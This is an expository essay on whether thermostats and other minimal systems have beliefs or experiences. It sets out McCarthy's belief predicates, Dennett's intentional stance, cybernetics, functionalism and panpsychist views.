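# Do simple machines have beliefs or experiences? Proto-belief and panpsychist views of thermostats, programs and other minimal systems

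## What is being claimed about thermostats and other simple machines

A thermostat keeps the temperature of a room, an oven or an engine near a chosen value by switching a source of heat or cold on and off. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a device this simple can have beliefs, and since the 1990s about whether it might also have experiences. Most of them are interested in thermostats as a test case for general theories of belief or consciousness. Almost everyone grants that people have beliefs and that bricks have none. A thermostat falls between the two, closer to the brick, because it responds to its surroundings and changes them but does very little else. Anyone with a general theory therefore has to say whether it counts thermostats as having beliefs or experiences, and several well-known theorists have had to defend answers that their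 critics find absurd.

### How a thermostat works

The old household thermostat for a gas furnace is the easiest kind to follow because all its parts are visible. Inside is a coil made of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the coil winds and unwinds as the air warms and cools, moving an electrical contact on its free end towards or away from a fixed contact. When the room cools enough, the contacts meet and current flows, opening a valve that lets gas into the furnace. As the furnace warms the room, the coil moves back, the contacts separate and the gas stops. A lever on the case rotates the whole coil, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet. No part of the device stores a number such as 20 for the chosen temperature. It compares the actual and chosen temperatures only through the gap between the contacts, which depends on the air temperature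 and the position of the lever.

A small magnet holds the contacts together slightly longer than the coil alone would. Engineers call the resulting lag hysteresis, and without it the furnace would switch on and off every few moments. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20°C with a margin of one degree either way. The heat comes on below 19 degrees, goes off above 21, and stays as it was in between. At 20 degrees the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last below 19 or above 21, so the switch carries one bit of information about the past. The thermostat can also go wrong. On a draughty windowsill, it will keep the furnace running in a room that is already warm, and most people would casually say that it "thinks" the room is cold.

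Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Reflections on Cybernetics*, calls the thermostat the favourite example of the early literature of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) because anyone can understand a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, which makes it easier to see what mentioning them would add. A thermostat also has no undiscovered mechanism that either side of the debate could appeal to.

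### Belief, desire, aboutness and experience

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in ordinary talk, where it tends to suggest religion or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual philosophical sense, in which to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case. This includes mundane beliefs that a person never stops to consider, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, an attitude toward a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, and a person can believe it, doubt it or hope for it.

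Desire is another such attitude. Believing that the room is warm and wanting it to be warm are attitudes to the same proposition. But if the room turns out to be cold, someone who believes it is warm should change her mind, while someone who wants it to be warm has a reason to change the room. People are tempted to attribute both attitudes to a thermostat because its coil moves with the room's temperature, and its lever sets the temperature to which the furnace heats the room.

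Beliefs and desires have intentionality, which means that they are about something. Intentionality in this sense has little to do with doing something on purpose. A belief can be about the weather even when it is false, and a child's wish can be about Father Christmas even though he does not exist. Rain makes a puddle wet, but most people would not call the puddle a thought about the rain. So if the angle of a thermostat's metal coil is about the temperature of a room, some difference between the coil and the puddle has to explain why.

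Phenomenal consciousness is different from belief. It is experience, such as the taste of coffee or the feeling of warmth on your face when you come indoors. Philosophers commonly say that there is something it is like to be in such a state. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, though there is nothing it is like for her to believe it at the time.

### Three claims and the gaps between them

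People who say that a thermostat has beliefs, or has a mind, may mean any of the following.

1. The usefulness claim: describing the machine as having beliefs is legitimate, because the description conveys or predicts something.
2. The proto-belief claim: the machine has belief-like states, whoever describes it and however they do so. A proto-belief is a state of a simple system that is supposedly of the same kind as a human belief, and differs from it only in complexity.
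3. The experience claim: there is something it is like to be the machine.

The usefulness claim does not entail the proto-belief claim. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a great sphere around the earth, even though no such sphere exists. Inferring that a machine has beliefs because it is useful to describe it that way requires a further premise, and the literature on belief offers two candidates. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true, whatever the internal machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. It seems natural to credit the alien with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Representationalists also require an internal state that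 has the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

Neither premise settles the thermostat's case by itself. The dispositions that go with a human belief include assenting to it, showing surprise when it proves false, drawing consequences from it and relying on it in plans. The thermostat has at most a trace of the last, so a dispositionalist who credits it with a belief would have to add that one disposition is enough for a very small belief. On the representational side, Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them towards deep water and away from toxic oxygen. He was willing to say that the magnets represent a direction, but not that the bacteria literally have full beliefs, since they lack associative learning and an integrated set of such representations. So a thermostat's coil might represent the temperature without the thermostat believing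 anything about it.

Researchers can study the usefulness claim without making any further claim. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that some researchers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents while others insist that these things only behave as if they were. They take an "as-if" approach, working out precisely what treating a system as an agent involves while remaining agnostic about whether a true agent needs anything more. The proto-belief claim also does not imply the usefulness claim. McCarthy concedes that the benefit of assigning beliefs to a single thermostat is modest, and someone could hold that the device has belief-like states that are hardly ever worth mentioning.

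Inferring experience from proto-belief requires a further premise. If the sleeping woman's belief about Paris can persist without any accompanying experience, then a belief-like state does not by itself guarantee experience. She is still capable of consciousness, however, and some philosophers maintain that only such beings can have beliefs. If they are right, a thermostat with beliefs would have to be capable of experience, but these philosophers usually argue that the thermostat has no beliefs because it is not conscious. Another possible premise is that experience accompanies all information processing, in which case the thermostat would have experience whether or not it had beliefs. The experience claim also does not entail the proto-belief claim, because a faint feeling that is not about anything would satisfy it.

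The main parties disagree about which of the three claims to accept. McCarthy defends the usefulness claim, and his rule assigning beliefs to the thermostat's states (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) brings him at least close to the proto-belief claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance, reliably and usefully predicts its behaviour, so for him a strong enough kind of usefulness amounts to belief. David Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that a thermostat might have extremely simple experience. John Searle rejects both proto-belief and experience in thermostats, and in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls McCarthy's remark his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the digital computer.

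### Panpsychism and panprotopsychism

The claim that thermostats have beliefs only slightly resembles panpsychism, the view that mentality, usually experience, is fundamental and found throughout nature. Readers new to the claim often confuse the two. In *Contemporary Panpsychism*, Turausky says that present-day panpsychists mean bare subjective experience and expressly exclude belief, desire, emotion and self-consciousness.

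Their case rests largely on the failure of the alternatives. Turausky reconstructs the version that Galen Strawson published in 2006. Strawson holds that experience is real, which he thinks is more certain than anything else, and that every real concrete thing is physical, so experience must be physical too. If physical stuff were in its basic nature wholly without experience, experience would have to emerge from it, as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not themselves liquid. Strawson thinks this common comparison fails because the shape, size, mass and charge of the molecules fully explain why water flows, whereas no such facts explain why anything feels. The emergence of experience would be brute, meaning that nothing in the stuff would account for it, and he considers brute emergence unintelligible. He concludes that at least some basic stuff is already experiential.

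Many materialists reject the step from a missing explanation of experience to a conclusion about the nature of matter. They think people have two very different sets of concepts for brain processes, one physical and one drawn from experience, and the mismatch makes a single process look like two. If that is right, the missing explanation reflects how people think about experience and is no evidence of a further ingredient in matter. Other critics are blunter, and Turausky quotes Colin McGinn's phrase "utter balderdash".

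Panpsychists also have to explain how a great many tiny experiences could add up to the single experience of a person. Panprotopsychism is the related view that basic things have properties that are not experiences but make up experience when suitably combined. Its defenders have to explain what these properties are and which combinations are suitable.

Neither panpsychism nor panprotopsychism by itself implies that a thermostat has an experience. A panpsychist may hold that each particle in the coil has a little experience but the coil has none of its own, much as a crowd of people need not be a further person. A panprotopsychist may hold that the metal is not arranged in the way experience requires. A more restricted view, which Turausky also counts as a strain of panpsychism, ties experience to informational or computational systems. The thermostat is an interesting case on this view because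 it is such a system, though only just.

The claim that a machine has beliefs differs from the claim that it has experiences. It concerns content, that is, what a state is about and whether it is true, and one can accept it while denying that the machine feels anything. It also applies only to some things. McCarthy designed his criteria so that a stone that neither changes nor behaves has no beliefs, while the most general form of panpsychism makes no distinction between the matter of a stone and the matter of a thermostat.

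### Purpose in machines before McCarthy

Self-regulating devices are much older than theories about them. *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self* cites an oil lamp that Philon of Byzantium built in the third century BC, in which the level of oil in the burner controlled the supply from a reservoir. Around 1620, Cornelis Drebbel used a mercury thermostat to regulate the heat of a chicken incubator. The claim that such devices have something in common with minds took its modern form during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

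With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned the idea into a short philosophical essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay proposed to study any object, living or not, only through its inputs and outputs. It called active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, and held that not all machines qualify. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose of its own. The difference is negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct the torpedo's course according to how far off it still is. They used the old word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way, but rejected its suggestion that a future event causes a present one.

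Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* uses a thermostat to show how simple a mechanism with negative feedback can be, though Rosenblueth and colleagues never mention one. Under their classification, a thermostat together with its furnace would count as active, purposeful and governed by feedback. It would not count as predictive, because it reacts only to the present temperature, whereas a cat extrapolates when it runs to where the mouse is going to be.

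Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that the likeness between machines and animals is more than verbal came from a movement disorder. A machine that tracks a moving light and corrects itself too strongly will swing from side to side in growing arcs and miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers conjectured from this that the cerebellum controls feedback in voluntary movement. The parallel supports a common mechanism for steering, but not a common capacity for belief. Purpose in their sense is closer to desire than to belief, and they make no claim about experience in machines.

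The essay is also ambiguous about whether purpose depends on an observer, and later writers inherited this ambiguity. Rosenblueth and colleagues define purpose by what "may be interpreted" as aimed at a goal, but they also say that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. The first formulation fits the claim that it is useful to attribute purpose to a thing, while the second fits a claim about the thing itself. A distinction that von Glasersfeld borrows from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask helps somewhat. The purpose *for* which a householder has a thermostat is a comfortable room, but the purpose *in* the thermostat is only to remove a difference between two values and contains nothing about rooms or comfort.

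In *Minds and machines* (1960, reprinted in 1975), Hilary Putnam argued that the traditional puzzles about mind and body arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure, and so have nothing to do with what may be special about human experience. One of his examples is privacy. It is odd to ask "How do I know I have a pain?" but not to ask how I know that Smith has one. Putnam found the same contrast in a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table specifying what it does next for each state it is in and each symbol it reads. It is similarly odd to ask how the machine ascertains that it is in state A.

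Putnam's argument does not apply directly to a thermostat, which cannot answer questions about its own structure, but the theory that he and others went on to develop does. Richard Rorty, in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014 reissue), describes how Putnam's analogy between the logical states of a machine and the mental states of a person led to the idea that mental states are functional states, which philosophers took up as an alternative to dualism, behaviourism and materialism. A functional state is defined by its causes and effects, so something made of metal might have the same functional states as nerve tissue. A thermostat clearly has functional states. It has two switch positions and three temperature ranges, so its complete table has six entries.

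In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block uses "liberalism" for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of this mistake, and Block accused functionalists of it too. A machine table with six entries can describe a thermostat, so a functionalist who denies that thermostats have minds has to say what more a table needs to describe a mind, and why.

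## McCarthy's definition of belief for machines

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy considers mental qualities such as belief, knowledge and intention one at a time and asks which of them a given machine has, rather than defining what a machine needs in order to have a mind. He expects the answers to differ from machine to machine, since existing machines have "rather varied little minds". He also says he will ignore any objection that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some further thing. This lets him discuss a thermostat's beliefs without first settling whether it can reason, speak or feel. His approach will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a machine can have beliefs only if it also has other mental abilities.

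McCarthy had a practical reason to define belief. A program that plans trips has to work out what a travel agent or an airline's computer knows, so its designer has to build in some account of knowledge and belief. He wanted an account exact enough to program, and he thought it would be easier to construct one for simple machines first and apply it to people later.

### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

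McCarthy has separate tests for whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful. He insists that it is legitimate partly to provoke those who regard all talk of machines having beliefs as sloppy.

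In either case, ascribing a belief to a machine has to rule something out, because a mental description that fitted every machine at every moment would be uninformative. "It believes the room is too cold" is informative only if the machine could have been in a different state, or if other machines are in different states.

The usefulness of ascribing beliefs is hardest to show for a program whose complete listing is available. The listing determines the program's behaviour, and in principle anyone could simulate the program and its environment without using the concept of belief. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to such a program anyway.

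1. People can read the program but usually cannot observe its state at a given moment. The facts they do have about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or nobody may know enough about the environment to set it up. Predicting what something with certain beliefs will do may take no computer at all.
3. Beliefs may support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
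4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind. A programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then search the code only for how the program represents that belief and what caused it.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy describes all six reasons as epistemological. They come from the limited knowledge and computing power of whoever is describing the program, and someone without those limits could do without the concept of belief. They therefore support the usefulness claim but give no independent grounds for thinking the program has beliefs.

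He does think that these limits would affect any intelligent being. He argues this using Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. Some patterns of cells can act as computers that copy themselves, and McCarthy imagines robots made of such patterns that know the complete physics of their world and its starting state. They still could not predict one another by simulation, because the simulation would run more slowly than the world. A shortcut that worked for every pattern would also be impossible, since a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else. He concludes, admittedly without a proof, that a successful robot would have to treat the others as acting on beliefs and goals. If he is right, belief remains a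 useful concept even for someone who knows all the physics. But the argument concerns rivals too complicated to simulate, so it does not apply to a thermostat, which anyone can simulate in their head.

### Concepts that belong to a rough theory

McCarthy attributes much of the difficulty of defining mental terms to weak methods of definition and proposes two new ones. The first defines a concept relative to an approximate theory. Suppose a detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and a rougher theory T′ describes it by a state s′. T′ applies only in some circumstances. When it does, some s′ corresponds to s, and the quantities the theories share have the same values in both. T′ may also contain quantities that match nothing in T. McCarthy thinks some mental concepts are like these quantities. They have a meaning within the rough theory, and nobody can make them more precise than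 that theory allows.

His example uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Let u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Suppose x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, u would be 5 if x were 2, because the theory allows x to change while y and z stay fixed. In the real world, whatever changed x might also have changed y, and then u might not be 5.

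People use such theories all the time. For example, one ski instructor says that a pupil fell because he did not bend his knees, and another says it was because he did not put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right, because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier's knees can vary while everything else stays the same. Neither has to imagine a whole alternative world. McCarthy wants to treat deliberate action in the same way. A machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This makes sense only in a theory where intentions can vary by themselves, and the distinction between deliberate and other outputs seems to disappear when the machine is described at the level of atoms.

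This approach separates two disputes about the thermostat. People who adopt a theory that assigns beliefs to thermostats can usually agree about what a particular thermostat believes. Most of the philosophical argument is about whether to adopt the theory.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy applies his other method to belief. He begins with a belief predicate B(s, p), a rule for when a machine in state s believes sentence p. Anyone who knows how a machine works can write such a rule by matching its states with sentences. Nothing so far excludes a silly rule, such as one by which a thermostat in a cold room believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A general formula that gave the right beliefs for any machine in any world would exclude it, but McCarthy thinks no such formula is possible.

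He therefore offers a second-order definition, a condition that a belief predicate must satisfy. He writes it β(W, M, B), meaning that B is a good belief predicate for the machine M in the world W. The person describing the machine chooses the language of the sentences p for convenience. It could be French, and the machine need not contain any sentences. McCarthy explains "good" as agreement with our ideas of what the machine would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. That explanation alone would be circular, but he adds seven criteria, numbered 2.1 to 2.7.

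Some of McCarthy's criteria concern how the beliefs fit together. The set of beliefs should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members (2.1). It should change reasonably over time, but not too fast, with new beliefs following from old ones or arriving as messages or observations (2.2). It should be as consistent as possible (2.3), although McCarthy accepts that both people and machines will sometimes have inconsistent beliefs.

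To account for rational action (2.4), McCarthy adds goals, which he treats as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". A belief predicate is better if it explains more of the machine's behaviour by the principle that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If the machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying (2.5). For some machines, the predicate will need to include introspective beliefs, such as a belief that they do not know how to fly to Boston (2.6).

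The last criterion is economy (2.7). Suppose B2 ascribes every belief that B1 ascribes, and some others. If B1 accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 accounts for, McCarthy prefers B1. He also prefers a predicate that applies to a whole family of machines to one that applies to a single machine.

These criteria are preferences, and McCarthy gives them no weights or minimum score. He thinks they should stay somewhat vague. Vagueness would be a serious fault if very different predicates satisfied the criteria equally well, but he argues by analogy with cryptograms that this will rarely happen. Someone solving a cryptogram guesses the cipher and parts of the message, and stops when the guesses yield a plausible text. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, yet people almost never find two different ones, except for very short cryptograms. McCarthy adds that if equally good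 but radically different ascriptions were common, we would notice hopeless ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe. To handle any remaining disagreement, he suggests that a machine believes p in state s provided that all the reasonably good predicates agree that it does.

The exception for short cryptograms matters here. A device with three relevant states is about as short a cryptogram as there could be.

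### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heat as it is when the temperature is within one degree of its setting. His simplest belief predicate assigns the thermostat one of three sentences, depending on its state: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" or "The room is OK". He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK. Futility Closet reprints an exchange in which John Searle asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy gave almost the same list.

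The thermostat has no other beliefs, such as beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or what it believes. McCarthy compares the predicate with his criteria only briefly, but a fuller comparison is possible.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Obvious consequences | Trivial at best | The thermostat does no reasoning, and McCarthy's list leaves out even "The room is not too hot" |
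| 2.2 Reasonable change | Met | New beliefs come from observing the temperature |
| 2.3 Consistency | Met trivially | It has only one belief about the room at a time |
| 2.4 Rational action | Met | It calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold, and stops the heat when it believes the room is too hot |
| 2.5 Communication | Met trivially | It sends commands and makes no assertions |
| 2.6 Introspection | Not met, though optional | It has no beliefs about itself |
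| 2.7 Economy | Met, but with rivals | A few sentences account for its behaviour, and they fit all simple thermostats |

The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never has more than one of them at a time. McCarthy attributes their consistency to their independence, but they are not fully independent, since a room cannot be both too hot and too cold. He also first describes the thermostat as sending the furnace a message that the room is too cold, then says that it communicates only commands. If the message were an assertion, it would properly meet the criterion.

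The thermostat does well on the criteria for observation, action and economy, but very poorly on those for inference, communication and self-knowledge. People who think observation and action are the core of belief will see this as support for the view that it has beliefs, but those who think a belief must be able to combine with other beliefs will not.

McCarthy thinks the case for ascribing beliefs improves when we consider all possible thermostats. Some measure the temperature with a metal coil and others with an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. This is a good reason to want a description that ignores the mechanism, but a weaker reason to choose a mental one, because "switches on the heat when the room falls below the chosen range" is equally general.

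McCarthy also suggests a rival belief predicate, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says it is unclear which predicate is better, though he would want beliefs about the actual temperature if he were considering errors in the thermometer. Under this predicate, a thermostat that registers 17 degrees in a room at 22 has a false belief about the temperature, off by five degrees.

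A smaller predicate would also work, on which the thermostat believes that the room needs heat whenever its contacts are closed and that the room needs no heat whenever they are open. Unlike McCarthy's three sentences, these two match the commands to the furnace exactly. Under his predicate, the thermostat believes at 20 degrees that the room is OK whether or not the furnace is burning. In a very cold room, all three predicates support the belief that the room needs heat, but they disagree at 20 degrees if the contacts are still closed. If all three are reasonably good, then by McCarthy's rule the thermostat in that state has no settled belief about whether the room needs heat.

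McCarthy could reply that these predicates are not radically different, since they are all about the room's temperature. But one could replace "room" with "sensor" throughout. A thermostat on a cold windowsill would then have a true belief about its sensor, whereas under McCarthy's predicate it has a false belief about the room. Both versions use the same number of sentences and explain the same switching. Preferring "room" seems to depend on what people use thermostats for, which is not among the seven criteria.

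### Faults, false beliefs and larger systems

Ascribing beliefs is most helpful when something goes wrong. McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular version of his argument, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy thinks the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks, and that the word "think" probably helped some users understand the warning.

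McCarthy gave a more complicated example from his own house, which had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water, and another on the furnace that kept the water at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the water but could not because a valve was stuck.

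Mental terms helped McCarthy list the possible faults in an orderly way and distinguish a false belief from an inability to act. A heating engineer could have made the same list by writing "sensor reads low" and "valve stuck", so the terms were mostly a convenience. The case is more useful as an example of McCarthy's restraint in ascribing beliefs. He says that the system could not turn off the water, but he sees no reason to say that it *knew* it could not. A better system would detect that its action had failed, report the failure and adapt. In his house, people had to do this themselves by turning everything off until the whole house cooled down.

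McCarthy also considers whether a thermostat still knows if the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace have been cut. He would like to say that it does, because this may help someone repair it, and because we may think of it as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts. This strains his account somewhat, because the thermostat no longer affects the furnace, so such an effect cannot be what makes its state a belief about the room. McCarthy has to appeal to what the thermostat would do if someone reconnected it, or to the kind of device it is.

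Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful with a time-sharing system, a program that lets many people use one computer at once. If the system will not run a user's program, it may believe that he does not want to run it, that he has just run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs a resource that is unavailable. People can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works. In a May 1983 draft of the popular article, McCarthy adds that the system's programmer might be able to translate such statements into facts about the computer's memory, but an ordinary user usually could not.

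A mental description of a machine can cover situations that a simple physical description leaves out. McCarthy (1983), in *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, considers a program that "wants more paper" in its printer. This means more than that the printer is out of paper, because the program may ask early if it expects a long job or if the competent operator is about to go off duty. It may also be wrong about how much paper is left. "Wants more paper" covers all these cases, including some that the speaker has not thought of. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has far less of this advantage, because so few things lead to it or follow from it.

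### Complexity and the easy cases

In the eighth note to his 1979 paper, McCarthy says that whether a machine has beliefs is not primarily a matter of complexity. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware, considered apart from the program it runs.

He does not explain the contrast, but his criteria suggest an explanation. Most of a car's parts move because other parts push them, not because they register some condition outside the car and act to bring it closer to a goal. Cruise control does this for speed, so it is a much better candidate for a belief than the rest of the car. On this view, whether a system has beliefs depends on how its states connect its observations with its actions.

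The note is compatible with the proto-belief claim that a thermostat's states differ from human beliefs only in complexity. Complexity might affect how many beliefs a system has without determining whether its states are beliefs at all. A hurricane is far more complex than a puddle, but on McCarthy's view neither need have any beliefs.

McCarthy (1983) argues in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* that leaving out thermostats because they are trivial would be like starting the number system with two. He agrees that nobody would need the concept of belief if there were only thermostats to think about. Zero and one can also seem unnecessary, because with zero things there is nothing to count and a single thing does not need counting, but mathematicians have found that the number system makes better sense with both. In the May draft, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

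The analogy shows that a trivial case can still belong to a theory. Whether it does depends on whether the theory's laws hold for it. The laws of arithmetic hold for zero and one, and are simpler to state when both are included. McCarthy's candidate for a law of belief, that a system does what it thinks will achieve its goals, holds for thermostats in a very thin sense. But mathematicians sometimes exclude a limiting case because that makes the laws simpler. They do not count 1 as a prime number, because if they did, whole numbers above 1 would no longer have only one factorisation into primes. If the most important laws of belief concern how beliefs combine in reasoning, psychologists might do better to leave the thermostat out.

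### Usefulness or belief?

McCarthy's examples establish the usefulness claim for time-sharing systems and make a modest case for it with thermostats. It is less clear whether he also establishes the proto-belief claim, and he puts his view in different ways. In a draft from December 1976, he says that ascribing beliefs to machines is correct and useful if done conservatively. By 1979 he says only that it is "sometimes correct". In the popular article, he says we need not ascribe to a bank's teller machine the thought that a customer has no money, although the customer should treat it "as if it knows". Later in the article, he says the machine has beliefs such as "There's enough money in the account".

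Several features of his account favour the stronger reading. He presents the 1979 paper as an attempt to define mental qualities in terms of a machine's states, not just to say when mental language is convenient. He also says that nobody should ascribe more mental qualities than a machine's structure and behaviour warrant, which suggests that an ascription can be wrong about the machine. And he does not think that understanding a machine makes its beliefs disappear. McCarthy (1979), in *Small Intentional Systems*, says that a householder may have no way to understand the heating except in terms of beliefs and goals. He thinks a theory would be awkward if it allowed the householder to use these terms but forbade them once the householder had studied the design.

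This is a good argument against making belief depend on ignorance, but it does not quite establish the proto-belief claim. Someone who learns how a planetarium works may still find it convenient to call its lights stars, even though they are not stars. For McCarthy's claim to be true, the thermostat must actually have the same kind of state as a person who believes that the room is cold.

McCarthy's test of legitimacy requires that ascribing a belief give the same information about a machine as about a person. Whether a thermostat passes depends on what that information is. If "Anna believes the room is too cold" means only that the temperature has put Anna in a state that will lead her to seek warmth, the thermostat may well pass. But people normally also expect Anna to know what a room is, to see that opening a window will make things worse, and to change her mind if someone shows her that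 the thermometer is broken. McCarthy denies that the thermostat has to understand the concept "too cold". He says the internal structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. On the richer reading, then, the sentence does not give the same information about Anna and the thermostat.

McCarthy could answer that Anna's further abilities come from her many other beliefs, and that her belief about the temperature would still be a belief without them. The proto-belief claim depends on this second point, which his seven criteria do not prove. A predicate can meet some of the criteria well and others only vacuously, and the list does not identify which are essential. Someone who accepts every fact in the table could therefore still deny that the thermostat believes anything.

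McCarthy's definition does not support the claim that simple machines have experiences. He explains awareness as belief in certain sentences, so in his sense a machine could be aware of the cold just by having the right belief about it, whether or not it felt anything.

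## Dennett's intentional systems and the thermostat

McCarthy never quite settled whether a thermostat really has beliefs if people can usefully describe it as having them. Daniel Dennett's theory answers this question by holding that having beliefs consists only in being predictable in a certain way. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recommends McCarthy's paper for its discussion of machines, including thermostats, and borrows his comparison with cryptograms. But McCarthy mainly wanted to know which set of beliefs best fits a given machine, while Dennett asks what makes anything, machine or person, a believer.

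### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. All three work on a household thermostat set to 20°C with a one-degree margin either way. Suppose the furnace is off and the room is cooling.

Someone who adopts the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. She measures the thermostat's coil, looks up how much its two metals shrink with each degree of cooling, and calculates when the contact on its free end will touch the fixed one. This takes a lot of work, but she can use it to predict breakdowns as well as normal operation. If she sees grease on the contacts, she can predict that the furnace will stay off.

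From the design stance, she ignores the metals and assumes that the device will do what its makers designed it to do. Given its setting and margin, she predicts that the heat will come on just below 19 degrees, and she would predict the same of an electronic model. Dennett's example is an alarm clock. Anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium, however, takes physics.

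Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. She might say that a thermostat wants the room to be at about 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder than that, and so will call for heat.

The three predictions agree, and the intentional one seems to add little. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances with a chess-playing computer, where the choice of stance matters much more. Nobody could predict the computer's next move by tracing electrical energy through its circuits, and the best programs of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the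 position, and expect the computer to make it. Such predictions are precarious, because they fail if the program plays badly or the machine breaks down, but they came true often enough to be useful.

Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a thing, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman at a party could easily work out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but nobody credits her with a belief about it, because she has no interest in the answer. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The thermostat on a cold windowsill doesn't fit this account well, because it is wrong about the room but has no stock of true beliefs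 that could explain the mistake.

### From prediction to belief

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition requires only that these ascriptions be useful, and Dennett pointed out that it does not imply that such systems really have beliefs. A chess player will make the same predictions whether she talks about the computer's beliefs, its "belief-analogues" or its store of information. He added that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who wants to predict it and how.

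By 1981, Dennett had gone much further and held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense. He presented this as a combination of two views usually thought incompatible. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, because there is an internal fact that observers can guess at more or less well. On the second, it is more like whether she has style, and the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett thought that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts behaviour.

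Dennett compares this to astrology. If horoscopes did predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", and it would be an objective fact about them that the method worked. As far as anyone knows, no such people exist, but intentional systems are everywhere. His examples include a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He also mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

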